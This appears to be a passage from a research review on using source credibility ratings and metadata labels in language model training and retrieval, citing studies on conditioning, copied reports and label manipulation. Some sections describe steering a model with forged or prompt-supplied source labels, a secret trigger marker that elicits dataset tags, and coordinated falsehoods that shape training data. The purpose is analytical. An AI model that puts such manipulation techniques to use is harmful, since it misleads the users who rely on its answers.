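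In Wikimedia Enterprise's own example, the model gave a 0.72 probability that an edit to the article on the 2024 Summer Olympics would be reverted. The editor had made 1,632 edits and said the change was meant to simplify one cell of a table. The signal predicts what Wikipedia's editors will accept, in keeping with their principle of "verifiability, not truth", and an edit can be unwelcome without being false. Protection is also ambiguous, because administrators protect pages that are at particular risk of vandalism. A protected page is harder to tamper with, but people also have more reason to tamper with it.

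The signals cover only Wikimedia's own projects. Volunteers in each language set their own rules, so an article may be protected in one language but not in another, and some signals exist only in certain languages.

### Language models as raters

The obvious way to label the rest of the web is to have a language model rate it. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, tested this on 7,523 sites from Lin and colleagues' list. The latest version of their study covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Each model was given only a site's address and asked for a credibility rating from 0 to 1, or −1 if it had no information about the site. On the 3,077 sites that all nine models rated, the average rank correlation was 0.79 between two models but only 0.50 between a model and the human experts.

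Yang and Menczer suspect that the models summarise descriptions of news outlets in their training data, which overlaps between companies. If so, agreement among nine models is weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent raters. Five of the models mistook aldf.com, the site of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. Larger models more often declined to rate obscure sites, while smaller ones were more likely to guess.

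The ratings also shifted with the political identity assigned to the models. When an added sentence told them that they identified as Republicans, all nine favoured right-leaning sites relative to the experts' ratings. When "Democrat" was used instead, eight favoured left-leaning sites. With no role assigned, seven still favoured left-leaning sites by a statistically significant margin. The ratings came closest to the experts' when the models were assigned the role of an Independent, so a developer could reduce the problem by using that role, though it is still worrying that one sentence can change thousands of ratings.

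All nine models date from 2024. Newer studies mostly set different tests, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.50. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) measured how credible a model that handles images and text considers different news brands, and found a correlation of 0.88 with MBFC. This is weak evidence of improvement, because the study covered only eight brands and its confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1.00. Newer models also aren't always better. In *MEDIAREF* (2026), two expert annotators judged background checks that models wrote on media sources. GPT-5 mini did worse than the older GPT-4o mini on relevance, informativeness and verifiability.

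Models do better when people give them explicit rules. For *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) worked with journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals on guidelines for judging the sources that chatbots cite. The guidelines sort sources into six types, such as scholarly, journalistic or informal, and flag media under state control. GPT-5.2, with instructions tuned on about 230 expert-labelled examples, then classified about 150 new ones. Its F1 score, which combines how often its labels are right with how many of the true cases it finds, averaged 0.75 across the six types and 0.95 for state control. This task is easier than rating credibility, since sources of any type can be right or wrong. The result also depends on the experts' judgement. The guidelines give Al Jazeera as an example of state control and the BBC as one of editorial independence, and a model that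 follows them well will reproduce both decisions.

*TRACE* (Chandra, El Filali and colleagues, 2026) has the same dependence. It describes a small model trained to score the text of a page, so that the model can rate sites that no organisation has covered. Each training article started with a score based on its source, calculated as 0.4 times MBFC's rating plus 0.35 times Ad Fontes Media's plus 0.25 times NewsGuard's. Most of the articles came out as highly reliable, so Chandra and colleagues made worse ones by damaging the text and multiplied the score by the share of information that three language models judged recoverable. Swapping words for their opposites multiplied the score by 0.4, so an article that started at 0.9 would get 0.36. Replacing common words with misspellings multiplied the score by 0.85, although the meaning was unchanged. A model trained this way learns to mark down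 bad spelling, and its training data never give a low score to a well-written false article from a highly rated outlet unless someone has damaged the text.

Using a model's ratings to select training text for the next model is circular, because the first model's ratings shape what the second learns, including how it rates media sources. Checking the ratings against NewsGuard or MBFC shows only whether the model agrees with those raters. Developers most need help with obscure sites, which lack expert ratings and which models know least about.

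### Proposals to use ratings in AI

NewsGuard first offered its ratings to AI developers in February 2023, under the name NewsGuard for AI. Its journalists would supply the ratings and a catalogue of false claims, and developers would use both in "supervised learning", which in practice means some form of finetuning. Developers could also show users the scores next to the sources a chatbot cites. Three months later, McCoole and Kane wrote in *Safeguarding Generative AI Models from Spreading Misinformation with Transparently Sourced Data* (2023), published on NewsGuard's website, that finetuning on the ratings would teach models to treat trustworthy sites and misinformation sites differently when presenting results. Neither text explains what a training example would look like.

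NewsGuard's current product page, *Detox Your AI*, goes further by offering ratings of 35,000 sources for "model training and RAG processes" (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the technical name for retrieval). "Model training" could include pretraining, though the page doesn't specify a stage. NewsGuard (2025) announced a narrower service, FAILSafe, in March of that year. It covers sites and false claims linked to Russian, Chinese and Iranian influence operations. NewsGuard suggests using the data to keep those sites out of retrieval and to stop a finished model from repeating the claims.

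Two other products don't require the developer to read the label. Since May 2026, a browser extension has shown users the scores of sources cited in ChatGPT and Gemini (NewsGuard, 2026). NewsGuard's own chatbot applies the ratings at retrieval. It draws on about 12,000 sources that the company considers reliable and shares revenue with the publishers it cites, according to *NewsGuard brings fact-checking chatbot to five European countries* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). A NewsGuard rating can therefore affect how much a publisher earns from NewsGuard.

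Wikimedia Enterprise suggests using its signals for "more precise training" of language models and for retrieval. Wikipedia's editors and the Wikimedia models would supply the labels, and the developer would read them while importing articles. Wikimedia Enterprise also encourages developers to repeat Wikipedia several times in their training data, which gives a single source extra weight.

The researchers Yang and Menczer suggest that developers add credibility information during pretraining or finetuning, or have search systems give the model a site's rating along with the site's text. The ratings would have to come from human experts at first. Since experts can't cover the whole web, Yang and Menczer also want automated systems in which a model gathers information about an unfamiliar site and rates it. This would help with obscure sites but bring back some of the circularity.

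A project by European public broadcasters would use labels in a news recommendation system rather than in training. *Public Service Algorithm* (2025) tested whether language models could rate individual articles against editorial values as human experts do. The test used only 30 articles, but rating articles one by one avoids assuming that everything on a website is equally good.

### What is known about developers' use of ratings

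Most of what developers have said about NewsGuard's ratings comes from Sibarium's June 2026 article. Anthropic and Microsoft told the Washington Free Beacon that they don't use NewsGuard data to train their models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind didn't respond. NewsGuard doesn't disclose its clients, but its chief operating officer, Matt Skibinski, wrote that "AI companies do not license our data about domestic news sites". He said FAILSafe had been the AI industry's only use of the company's data, and that AI companies were welcome to license the rest.

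Skibinski's statement fits awkwardly with NewsGuard's own publications. *Detox Your AI* advertises the full set of ratings for model training, and the company description at the end of the FAILSafe announcement says that NewsGuard's data "are deployed to fine-tune" generative AI models. The advertisement is consistent with Skibinski's statement, since a company can offer a product that nobody buys. The description is harder to reconcile because it presents fine-tuning as already happening. It could refer to the data on foreign influence operations, but the announcement describes those data as a tool for guardrails and retrieval. NewsGuard had reasons to shade both accounts. Suggesting wide use helps it sell the data, while Skibinski was answering a critical reporter at a conservative outlet when Republican officials were attacking the ratings.

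The denials by Anthropic and Microsoft are also limited to NewsGuard's data. A developer could instead use PC1, a private list of favoured sites or scores from its own models. Ai2's published pipeline for Olmo 3 includes no credibility rating. The available hints about closed models concern retrieval. Yang and Menczer note that leaked instructions for popular chatbots appear to tell them to consider the quality and credibility of sources when searching the web, though the companies haven't confirmed that the leaks are genuine.

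## What theory predicts about labels in training

The proposals to train on credibility labels contain little about how a label would affect a model once training starts. Part of the effect follows from the loss, the number that training reduces, and the rest depends on how publishers behave once a label is worth having.

### The loss with and without a label

The loss measures how badly a model predicts its training text. If a document x consists of the tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, its ordinary loss is

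L = −log p(x) = −log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁) − log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) − …

where p is the probability that the model assigns and the vertical bar means "given". With logarithms to base 2, a token costs one bit if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, and three bits if the model gave it 1/8. Training lowers the total over all documents.

Let m be the document's label. Filtering and weighting multiply the document's loss by a number that depends on the label:

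L = −w(m) log p(x)

For filtering, w(m) is either 0 or 1. For weighting it can be any positive number, such as 2 for a document included twice. Conditioning counts every document in full but lets the model see the label first:

L = −log p(x | m)

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on a large model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes a variant of this. The developers put a short string in front of each training example, giving its content type, language, domain and source. At first they also trained the model to predict the string, which adds −log p(m) to the loss. Later they dropped that term and computed the loss only on the text.

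An invented corpus shows how the methods differ. Suppose a town's water is contaminated, and 100 pages contain the words "Tests found the town's water to be", followed by "safe" on 90 pages and "contaminated" on 10. Eighty of the "safe" pages are on sites with a low credibility rating. The other 20 pages, ten of each kind, are on sites with a high rating. Ordinary training pushes the model towards a probability of 0.9 for "safe", because matching the frequencies in the corpus minimises the loss. Filtering out the low-rated sites lowers this to 0.5, and giving their pages a weight of one quarter lowers it to 0.75.

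Conditioning produces an answer of 1.0 after a low rating and 0.5 after a high one. If a user asks about the water without supplying a rating, an ideal model averages the two in proportion to the number of pages with each rating, which gives 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, the same answer as ordinary training. In theory, then, conditioning alone doesn't change the default answer. To change it, the developer also has to supply the "high rating" label when the model is in use, or give the model some other reason to prefer the high-rated sites.

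For a prompt x and a continuation y, the general formula is

p(y | x) = Σₘ p(m | x) p(y | x, m)

where the sum runs over the possible labels. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, use this decomposition to explain a drawback. A model that often receives the label gets less practice at working out p(m | x), the probable label given the text. It should therefore do worse on short prompts that contain few clues, and it did in their experiments on artificial languages.

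The same term is a security problem because whoever writes the prompt controls it, as Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steerable by Design*. In their example, a few sentences in the style of Reddit could make the model continue as if the whole text came from Reddit. Supplying the label directly removes the term, but if the label is ordinary text, a user can type a false one. Castillo and colleagues avoid this by feeding their control signals through a separate part of the model that the text can't alter.

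### Predicting a source and believing it

A model gains from a label only where the label helps predict the text. In the invented corpus, the rating reduces the average uncertainty about the last word by 0.27 bits, from 0.47 to 0.20. In general, as Castillo and colleagues show, the lowest achievable loss falls from H(Y | C) to H(Y | C, F), where H is the average uncertainty, Y the coming text, C the text so far and F the label. The difference is the conditional mutual information, I(Y; F | C). Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) proved in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* that, when the thing to predict has at least three possible values, conditional mutual information is, up to a constant factor, the only measure of a label's predictive benefit that meets a basic consistency requirement.

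A label does not lower the loss if the preceding text already reveals it, for instance because the page opens with the outlet's name, or if high-rated and low-rated sites publish the same things. In theory, a rating of a whole website also adds nothing to a label that contains the web address, since the address determines the rating. In practice, the rating could still help with sites that appear only a few times, because the model can apply what it learned from other sites with the same score. A rating can also lower the loss in ways unrelated to accuracy, such as by helping the model predict spelling or sentence length.

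A model can minimize the loss without treating high-rated sites as right, because the objective rewards it only for predicting what each kind of site writes. After a low rating, the loss is lowest when the model predicts "safe" with certainty, even though the water is contaminated. If someone swapped the two ratings on every page in the corpus, the lowest achievable loss would be the same.

Any reason to believe one kind of site over another has to come from the rest of the corpus. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, give the example of a Wikipedia article, which is probably more useful than a post on the forum 4chan for predicting other documents. In their finetuning experiments, models absorbed more from new statements bearing a tag that had previously marked useful ones, although nothing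 in the loss on the new statements rewarded this. They suggest two mechanisms, which could both operate:

- Training may settle the model into a state where an adjustment that helps it predict a statement with the useful tag also helps it answer questions about the same subject.
- The model may store statements with different tags in different places and learn to draw on the place that has helped before.

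Measurements of the adjustments gave some support to the first explanation, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't consider the matter settled. The difference between tags disappeared when the tags no longer indicated which statements were consistent with the rest of the data.

Without such a cue, ordinary training only sometimes protects a model against falsehood. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct solution 59 percent of the probability, measured against every error that could have occurred. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution's share was between 43.5 and 48.8 percent at the four model sizes tested, so it was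 no more probable than the false one. The correct solution was more probable when the errors followed one other false rule, for reasons Krestnikov can't explain. The models were tiny by current standards, but the result is a reason to worry about coordinated falsehoods, which are consistent by design.

### Ten pages with one origin

Labels can also show how much evidence a set of pages contains. In an example with invented figures, the claim "the water is safe" starts at even odds. Ten pages from one network assert it, and pages of this kind are right 60 percent of the time. One source that is right 90 percent of the time denies it.

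Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a claim by a factor for each piece of evidence: the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. An assertion by a 60-percent source has a factor of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. A denial by a 90-percent source has a factor of 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. If the ten pages are independent,

odds = 1.5¹⁰ × 1/9 ≈ 6.4, a probability of about 0.87.

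Now suppose an origin label reveals that all ten pages reproduce one press release. Together they count as a single report, and

odds = 1.5 × 1/9 ≈ 0.17, a probability of about 0.14.

The label reverses the conclusion without giving any information about the sources' credibility. It would matter even if no source were known to be more reliable than another. If the lone dissenter, like the pages, were right only 60 percent of the time, the claim's probability would be 0.97 with ten independent pages and 0.50 with ten copies.

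Even a skilled reader can't always make up for a missing origin label by studying the text. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves this for two identical reports that are each right 70 percent of the time. If one is a copy of the other, the probability that they are right is 0.70. If they are independent, it is about 0.845. Someone who sees only the reports has to give the same answer in both cases, and will be off by at least 0.07 in one of them. Similar wording is a useful clue to copying, but copyists can rephrase and independent witnesses can use the same words.

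In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found that 18.9 percent of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy at another outlet in the sample. Their detector, which compares wording, recognised 92 percent of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that a language model had rewritten. The deduplication in a standard pipeline probably misses such rewrites too, and an origin label that survived the rewriting would make them detectable.

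### How far the Bayesian example holds

The calculation assumes known reliabilities, which existing ratings don't provide. A NewsGuard score of 60 doesn't mean that 60 percent of a site's claims are true, and a network's overall record is little help in judging the one story it has been paid to spread. Small errors in reliability matter most when a developer wrongly treats the ten pages as independent, because the calculation then applies the same error ten times. If the pages are right 55 percent of the time instead of 60, the calculated probability falls from 0.87 to 0.45. If the developer counts the copies as one source, it falls only from 0.14 to 0.12.

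Independence is rarely all or nothing either. Two newspapers with the same owner may both send reporters to the waterworks. For m reports whose errors have a correlation of ρ, Bara derives an effective number of independent reports:

m / [1 + ρ(m − 1)]

Ten reports with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.7 independent ones, and adding more reports could never raise that above 3.3. The formula is exact only for errors that follow a bell curve, but it shows why counting all reports with a shared origin as one can throw evidence away. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated exact values for yes-or-no reports that are right 65 percent of the time. Three agreeing reports were worth 3.0, 1.70, 1.27 or 1.0 independent ones, depending on how closely they followed their common source. A useful origin label would therefore record what was copied as well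 as who published it. Even then, different names on two pages wouldn't prove independence, because the publishers might share an unrecorded source or have agreed on the same lie.

The weakest assumption is that a model would weigh evidence as Bayes' rule prescribes. Metales and colleagues showed four models false claims about invented people. Microsoft's phi4 accepted 21 percent of them after one report, 90 percent after three identical reports from different outlets, and 50 percent after ten, a pattern inconsistent with Bayes' rule. A note saying that three reports were reprints of one story made no significant difference to phi4. The same note had too strong an effect on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accepted 64 percent of the false claims after a single report without a note but none after three reports with the note, when it also rejected true claims.

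Newer models can follow a rule about origins precisely, but this helps only if the rule is right. Shao and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to count each source once. Both models followed the instruction almost exactly, and when the reports were in fact independent, the models' answers moved away from the correct probability. Models may also accept false labels. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a claimed origin changes how much weight models give a message, even when nothing verifies the claim.

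All of these tests gave the model the reports side by side in a prompt. In training, the pages may be billions of tokens apart, and the loss includes no check for whether they share an origin. It is safer for the developer to do the counting before training. Metales and colleagues simulated this with a small model that kept learning from a news stream, while a second model decided which claims to let in. When the second model was given only one report from each detected group of copies, it accepted 10 to 24 percentage points fewer of the copied lies. The share of true claims it accepted fell by at most 4.2 points on average. The method did not help against outlets that had coordinated without copying each other.

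### Who will pay for a label

So far the labels have been accurate, but publishers have a reason to seek a label that affects training. The economist Michael Spence analysed a similar problem in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), in which employers can't observe ability and use education as a sign of it. In his example, able workers are worth 2 to an employer and others are worth 1. Reaching education level y costs an able worker y/2 and a less able worker y. If an employer pays 2 to anyone at or above some level y* and 1 to everyone else, reaching y* raises a worker's pay by 1. Able workers will get that much education if y*/2 is less than 1, and the others won't if y* is more than 1. Education therefore separates the two groups when y* is between 1 and 2, even though the model assumes that it teaches them nothing.

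For a credibility label, let b be the benefit of having it, c_H the cost to an honest publisher and c_D the cost to a dishonest one. The label separates them only if

c_H ≤ b < c_D

Suppose, as an illustration, that meeting a rater's criteria costs an honest newspaper $2,000 a year. It would cost a site that invents stories $10,000, mostly from imitating a newsroom and losing income from the stories it would have to drop. If the label brings in $1,000 a year from readers, neither applies. If it brings in $3,000, only the newspaper applies, so the label distinguishes the two. Now suppose that AI developers start giving extra weight to labelled sites, and that each developer's use of the label is worth another $2,500 a year to a publisher who wants to influence what models assert. With two developers, the label's total annual benefit, b, is $8,000, and still only the newspaper applies. With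 a third, b reaches $10,500 and the fabricator applies too.

The label was accurate when the third developer tested it, but using it made it inaccurate. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The benefit also differs between publishers. A government that wants chatbots to repeat its account of a war may value the label far more than any newspaper does, so it could violate the condition while b is still low for everyone else.

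*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models a decision-maker in a position like the developer's. In the model, the more strongly a decision depends on a piece of data, the more people manipulate the data and the less informative it becomes. The decision-maker could keep re-estimating how far to rely on the data until the estimate stops changing, for example at a sensitivity of 0.7. Frankel and Kartik show that it is better to commit to a lower sensitivity, such as 0.6, because a small reduction loses less from underusing the data than it gains from reduced manipulation. For training, this would mean letting a label change a document's weight by less than the label's current accuracy seems to justify. Competition makes that hard to sustain, because a developer who underuses a good label bears the whole loss, while every developer who uses the label benefits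 from the reduced manipulation.

The alternative is to keep c_D high. Criteria that are equally easy for everyone to meet can't do this, and many formal criteria come close to that. Naming an owner or adding a contact page is about as easy for a fabricator as for a newspaper, unless the fabricator has something to hide. A ban on false stories is harder for a fabricator to meet because its business depends on them, provided that the rater checks actual articles and keeps checking after awarding the label. Spence notes that a reputation can serve as a signalling cost for those who return to the market often. A label that takes years to earn and that a publisher loses after one proven fabrication would make use of reputation in this way, as long as the publisher can't start again under a new name. The drawback is that new and small honest publishers would also have to wait.

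Origin labels need a different kind of cost. A certificate costs honest and dishonest signers about the same, so it can't separate them, but it can make posing as many publishers expensive. In the Bayesian example, the network needs six apparently independent pages to outweigh the 90-percent source. The deception costs nothing if extra identities are free, but $30,000 if each identity requires a separately registered company at $5,000 (another invented figure).

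## Experiments that add source labels during pretraining

Most experiments with source labels in pretraining have used web addresses as the labels, because crawled corpora already contain them. They have mainly measured how fast a model learns and how much the label controls the model's output.

### Control codes and junk data

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) at the software company Salesforce trained CTRL, an early large language model, with source labels. It had 1.63 billion parameters and learned from 140 gigabytes of text, including Wikipedia, Amazon reviews and posts from 45 sections of the forum Reddit. Every training sequence began with a code for its source, and pages from one web collection also began with their web address. After training, the code largely determined what kind of text the model wrote. Given the opening words "A knife", it wrote a horror story after the code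 "Horror" and a product review with a rating of 4.0 after "Reviews". Invented addresses worked too, and could set an article's subject or date. The model can also be used to find the code that makes a given text most probable, which gives a rough guess at where such text comes from.

In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li studied how language models store facts. They generated biographies of invented people, each with six attributes, such as a birth date and an employer, that total about 47.6 bits of information per person. Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters could store about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and at least one bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times.

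Allen-Zhu and Li then mixed the biographies with junk. According to their slides on *Physics of Language Models*, the model could store up to 20 times fewer facts from the biographies when junk made up seven eighths of the training tokens, even though it still saw each of those facts 100 times. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters that could have held two million biographies would hold about 100,000. As a "simple fix", they recommend putting a domain name such as wikipedia.org in front of every training document. In the experiment itself, they put a special token in front of the biographies, which helped the model remember them.

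This was an unusually easy case for a label because there were only two artificial sources, and the token marked exactly the text worth remembering. The size of the benefit may also be hard to extrapolate to other models. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that when a small amount of fact-rich text is mixed with web text, a model's knowledge of the fact-rich part can jump instead of growing smoothly.

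### Web addresses at a realistic scale

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested web addresses as source labels for ordinary web text. For the first 90 percent of training, their method, MeCo, puts the domain name (en.wikipedia.org, for example) in front of each document and computes the loss only on the document. For the last 10 percent, it leaves the names out so that the model learns to work without them. Without this "cooldown", a model trained with labels averaged 50.3 percent on ten standard tests when the labels were left out, compared with 55.7 percent for a model that never saw labels.

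The main comparison used models with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens from DCLM, a filtered web corpus. MeCo raised the average score from 55.7 to 56.7. A model trained without labels needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so MeCo matched it with a third less data. Gao and colleagues also found gains in models with 600 million, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and on two other web corpora.

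The one-third saving in data and the one-point gain describe the same result. The saving sounds more impressive because scores rise slowly late in training, so even a small improvement takes a lot of data. The gain was also uneven across the ten tests. OpenBookQA (school science) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) account for 85 percent of it, and scores fell on three others. Gao and colleagues had the resources for only one run per setting, though they argue that the variation between runs should be small. The results were consistent across model sizes and corpora, which is better evidence than any single score.

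MeCo did not make the model better at predicting unlabelled text. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 13.3, compared with 13.2 for the model trained without labels. The benefit appeared only on the tests, and Gao and colleagues don't know how MeCo produces it.

### Scrambled addresses

Gao and colleagues tested whether domain names help because the model learns that Wikipedia, for example, is a good source. They replaced each name with a random string, so that every page from one site might carry the label 7dsjuj3a-olp0. The average score was again 56.7. Topic labels of two or three words, written for each document by another language model, did about as well, at 56.6, but producing them took roughly as much computing as training the 1.6-billion-parameter model itself. Labels that gave only the last part of the domain, such as "org", did worse.

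The model therefore didn't need meaningful names, only a way to tell which documents belonged together. Gao and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may learn which groups are useful and prioritise them, or it may simply organise what it learns more effectively, without distinguishing groups by quality. The experiment with scrambled names doesn't show which is right, because a model could still learn from the documents that everything marked 7dsjuj3a-olp0 is informative.

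This result is discouraging for credibility labels. The experiment produced the full benefit without the outside judgement of quality that a rating would supply. A rating would also remove much of the grouping that did help, since a local newspaper and a medical journal that both scored 100 would have the same label.

### Quality scores and topics

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) compared several kinds of label in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. Depending on the model, the label was the page's full web address, a quality score for educational value assigned by a small program, or one of 576 combinations of topic and format. Instead of using a cooldown, they left a random tenth of the training text unlabeled.

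A model trained with web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match an unlabelled model trained on 100 billion. Quality scores and topics did not speed up training. A model given both the address and the quality score did worse than one given the address alone, and its final average was slightly below the unlabelled model's.

The address raised the average over nine tests from 46.7 to 47.8 when each question came after five solved examples. Without the examples, the average rose only to 46.9, which could easily be chance. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi also tried MeCo's schedule, with the cooldown at the end, and saw no improvement. They suggest differences in data, models and testing software as possible reasons. Their own labelled model did learn faster, so the failure casts more doubt on MeCo's recipe than on address labels in general.

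The quality scores had a handicap that Fan and a partly different group examined later. FineWeb-Edu includes only pages that score at least 3 out of 5, and rounding leaves just three possible labels. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, kept the first decimal place and had a language model write more specific topic labels. They found these averages on the same nine tests, with five solved examples:

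| Label in front of the text | Average score (percent) |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Quality score, rounded to a whole number | 46.6 |
| Quality score, to one decimal place | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, written freely by a model | 47.3 |
| Five meaningless tokens | 47.1 |

The model trained with the finer quality score matched the unlabelled one after 60 billion tokens, so the score saved as much data as the address did. The finer topics saved about 20 billion tokens. Combining the address with the finer score sped up early learning, but the advantage disappeared by the end of training.

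These results make a quality label look more promising, but the model trained with the five meaningless tokens also improved, even though those tokens were the same for every document and so contained no information about it. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues found that the model's attention to the tokens differed between good and bad documents, as if it had used them to store its own estimate of quality. Some of the benefit of a label may therefore come from giving the model a place to store information. Some of the measured improvement may also be due to chance. The scores for labels that beat the unlabelled model are averages over three runs, but the unlabelled score of 46.7 appears to come from a single run. If that run scored unusually low, the comparison overstates the benefit of every label.

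Labels can also go at the end of a document, so that the model has to predict them. This generally worked less well, though the better labels in this position still reduced the data needed by about a fifth. The rounded quality score was more useful there than the precise one. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues think a model predicting the precise score specialises too much in that task.

The program that produced these quality scores looked for educational writing and didn't check facts, so the scores aren't credibility labels. A score on NewsGuard's 100-point scale would be fine-grained in form, but nobody in these studies tried one.

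### When labels hurt

The effect of solved examples agrees with Higuchi and colleagues' experiments on artificial languages. They theorize that a model trained with labels gets less practice at guessing the label from the text. Artificial languages make this easy to check because the experimenter knows every sentence's true label and can automatically test whether the sentence is grammatical.

Each sentence starts as one symbol. A rule replaces the symbol with two or three others, further rules do the same to those, and after five rounds the sentence has between 32 and 243 symbols. In each round there are two possible sets of rules, which makes 2⁵ = 32 grammars. The label reveals which set applies in the first one, three or all five rounds. Higuchi and colleagues trained small models in which half of the sentences had labels, then gave them the beginning of a sentence without a label and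 counted how often they completed it grammatically:

| Rounds that the label reveals | 5-symbol prompt | 10-symbol prompt | 25-symbol prompt | 50-symbol prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Given a five-symbol prompt, the model trained on the most detailed labels never wrote a grammatical sentence, while the unlabelled model did four times out of five. With prompts of 25 symbols or more, partial labels gave a small advantage. The most detailed label gave almost no advantage at any length, which does not fit well with the finding that finer labels work better on web text.

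Higuchi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to identify the grammar from the models' internal activity. Near the start of a sentence, the classifiers did no better than guessing on the models trained with the more detailed labels. But average prediction error was the same for all the models, so a developer who monitored only that error would have missed the problem.

Short prompts are less of a problem with real text, because a few English words reveal far more about their source than five symbols of an invented language. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi saw neither a gain nor a collapse on short prompts. However, most of these studies measured the gain with several solved examples in the prompt, whereas many people ask chatbots short questions.

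### Steering a model with an address

The effect of labels on what a model writes is easier to see. Gao and colleagues gave their 1.6-billion-parameter model common-sense questions without solved examples. It answered 54.7 percent correctly with no label, 53.6 percent when the prompt began with the web address of the forum 4chan, and 60.9 percent when it began with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site. Giving the model a Wikipedia address also reduced the toxicity of its open-ended writing several-fold.

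Much of the difference between the Fact Monster and 4chan results may come from the sites' format rather than their credibility. A trivia site consists of questions with short answers, which is the format of the test. Gao and colleagues also report better results on common-knowledge questions with factquizmaster.com, an address they invented. The site has no record of accuracy, so the model must have relied on the words in its name. This kind of steering needs meaningful names, though the gain in learning speed does not.

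Topic labels steer well too, even though they didn't speed up training in the first study by Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi. Supplying a suitable topic during the test raised the average from 46.7 to 47.5. "Quality Score: 5" raised it from 46.6 to 47.0 in the model trained on quality scores. A developer can also amplify a label. The model computes a score for each possible next token, once with the label and once without it, and the software then combines the two:

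amplified score = s₀ + γ(s₁ − s₀)

Here s₀ is the score without the label and s₁ is the score with it. Setting γ to 1 gives the label its ordinary influence. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi mostly used 1.5, which increases that influence by half. A credibility label could work the same way, though exaggerating the style of reputable sites wouldn't necessarily make the content more accurate.

*MAPLE* comes closest to testing whether a label changes a model's answer to a factual question. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos trained models on 41.9 billion tokens of English-language news, with or without each article's address, country and continent. They then asked 1,700 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census. They asked each question with two different countries in the label and counted how often the model's preference moved towards the right answer for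 both.

The 3-billion-parameter model trained on plain text already did this for 21.4 percent of the questions, and training with labels raised the figure to 24.1 percent. For the 1-billion-parameter models, the figures were 6.0 and 7.8 percent. Most of the effect thus came from naming the country when asking the question, which needs no change to training. In a separate test of prediction, the address was the most useful of the three labels. No label made up for leaving a continent's news out of the corpus.

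The largest of these experimental models had 8 billion parameters. StepFun cited this line of research when it put labels in front of the training text for a larger model, *Step 3.5 Flash*, but using labels in a large model doesn't show how much they help. An address may also help less as models get better at recognising a source from its text.

### Models that name their training data

Labels could also help a developer trace an answer to the data behind it. In 2024, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues proposed "source-aware training", in which the developer attaches an identifier to each document so that the model can later cite that document. *Beyond URLs*, by Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, describes this method as a light extra stage after pretraining. The identifier goes after the document, so the model learns to produce it from the content.

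In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply source labels to whole datasets. They further trained two existing 8-billion-parameter models on five datasets, each with its own tag. Four datasets were used for training on example conversations and one for reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Half of the method is ordinary training. The other half places a secret marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. A developer who later adds the marker to a question gets both an answer and a tag.

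On new questions from the same five collections, the models gave the right tag about 96 percent of the time. A separate classifier with 1 billion parameters, which predicted the dataset from the finished answer, did slightly better at about 98 percent. The models did better than outside methods when Mo and colleagues restricted answers to a single letter, which left those methods almost nothing to analyse. The models still identified the right dataset in most cases. A developer could also block one dataset by putting its tag in the prompt, which made the models refuse nearly all questions related to it and almost no others.

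This is a limited tool for finding the source of a false claim. The five datasets were easy to tell apart, since one consists of medical conversations and another tests knowledge of dangerous weapons. Websites would be harder to tell apart because millions of them cover the same subjects, and a single tag for "web pages" would be of little use. The tag is also a prediction that identifies the dataset an answer resembles, which may not be the one that caused it. If ten sites repeated the false report about the tap water, the model might name any of them, or a reliable site that usually covers such stories.

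### Leaving out AI-written text

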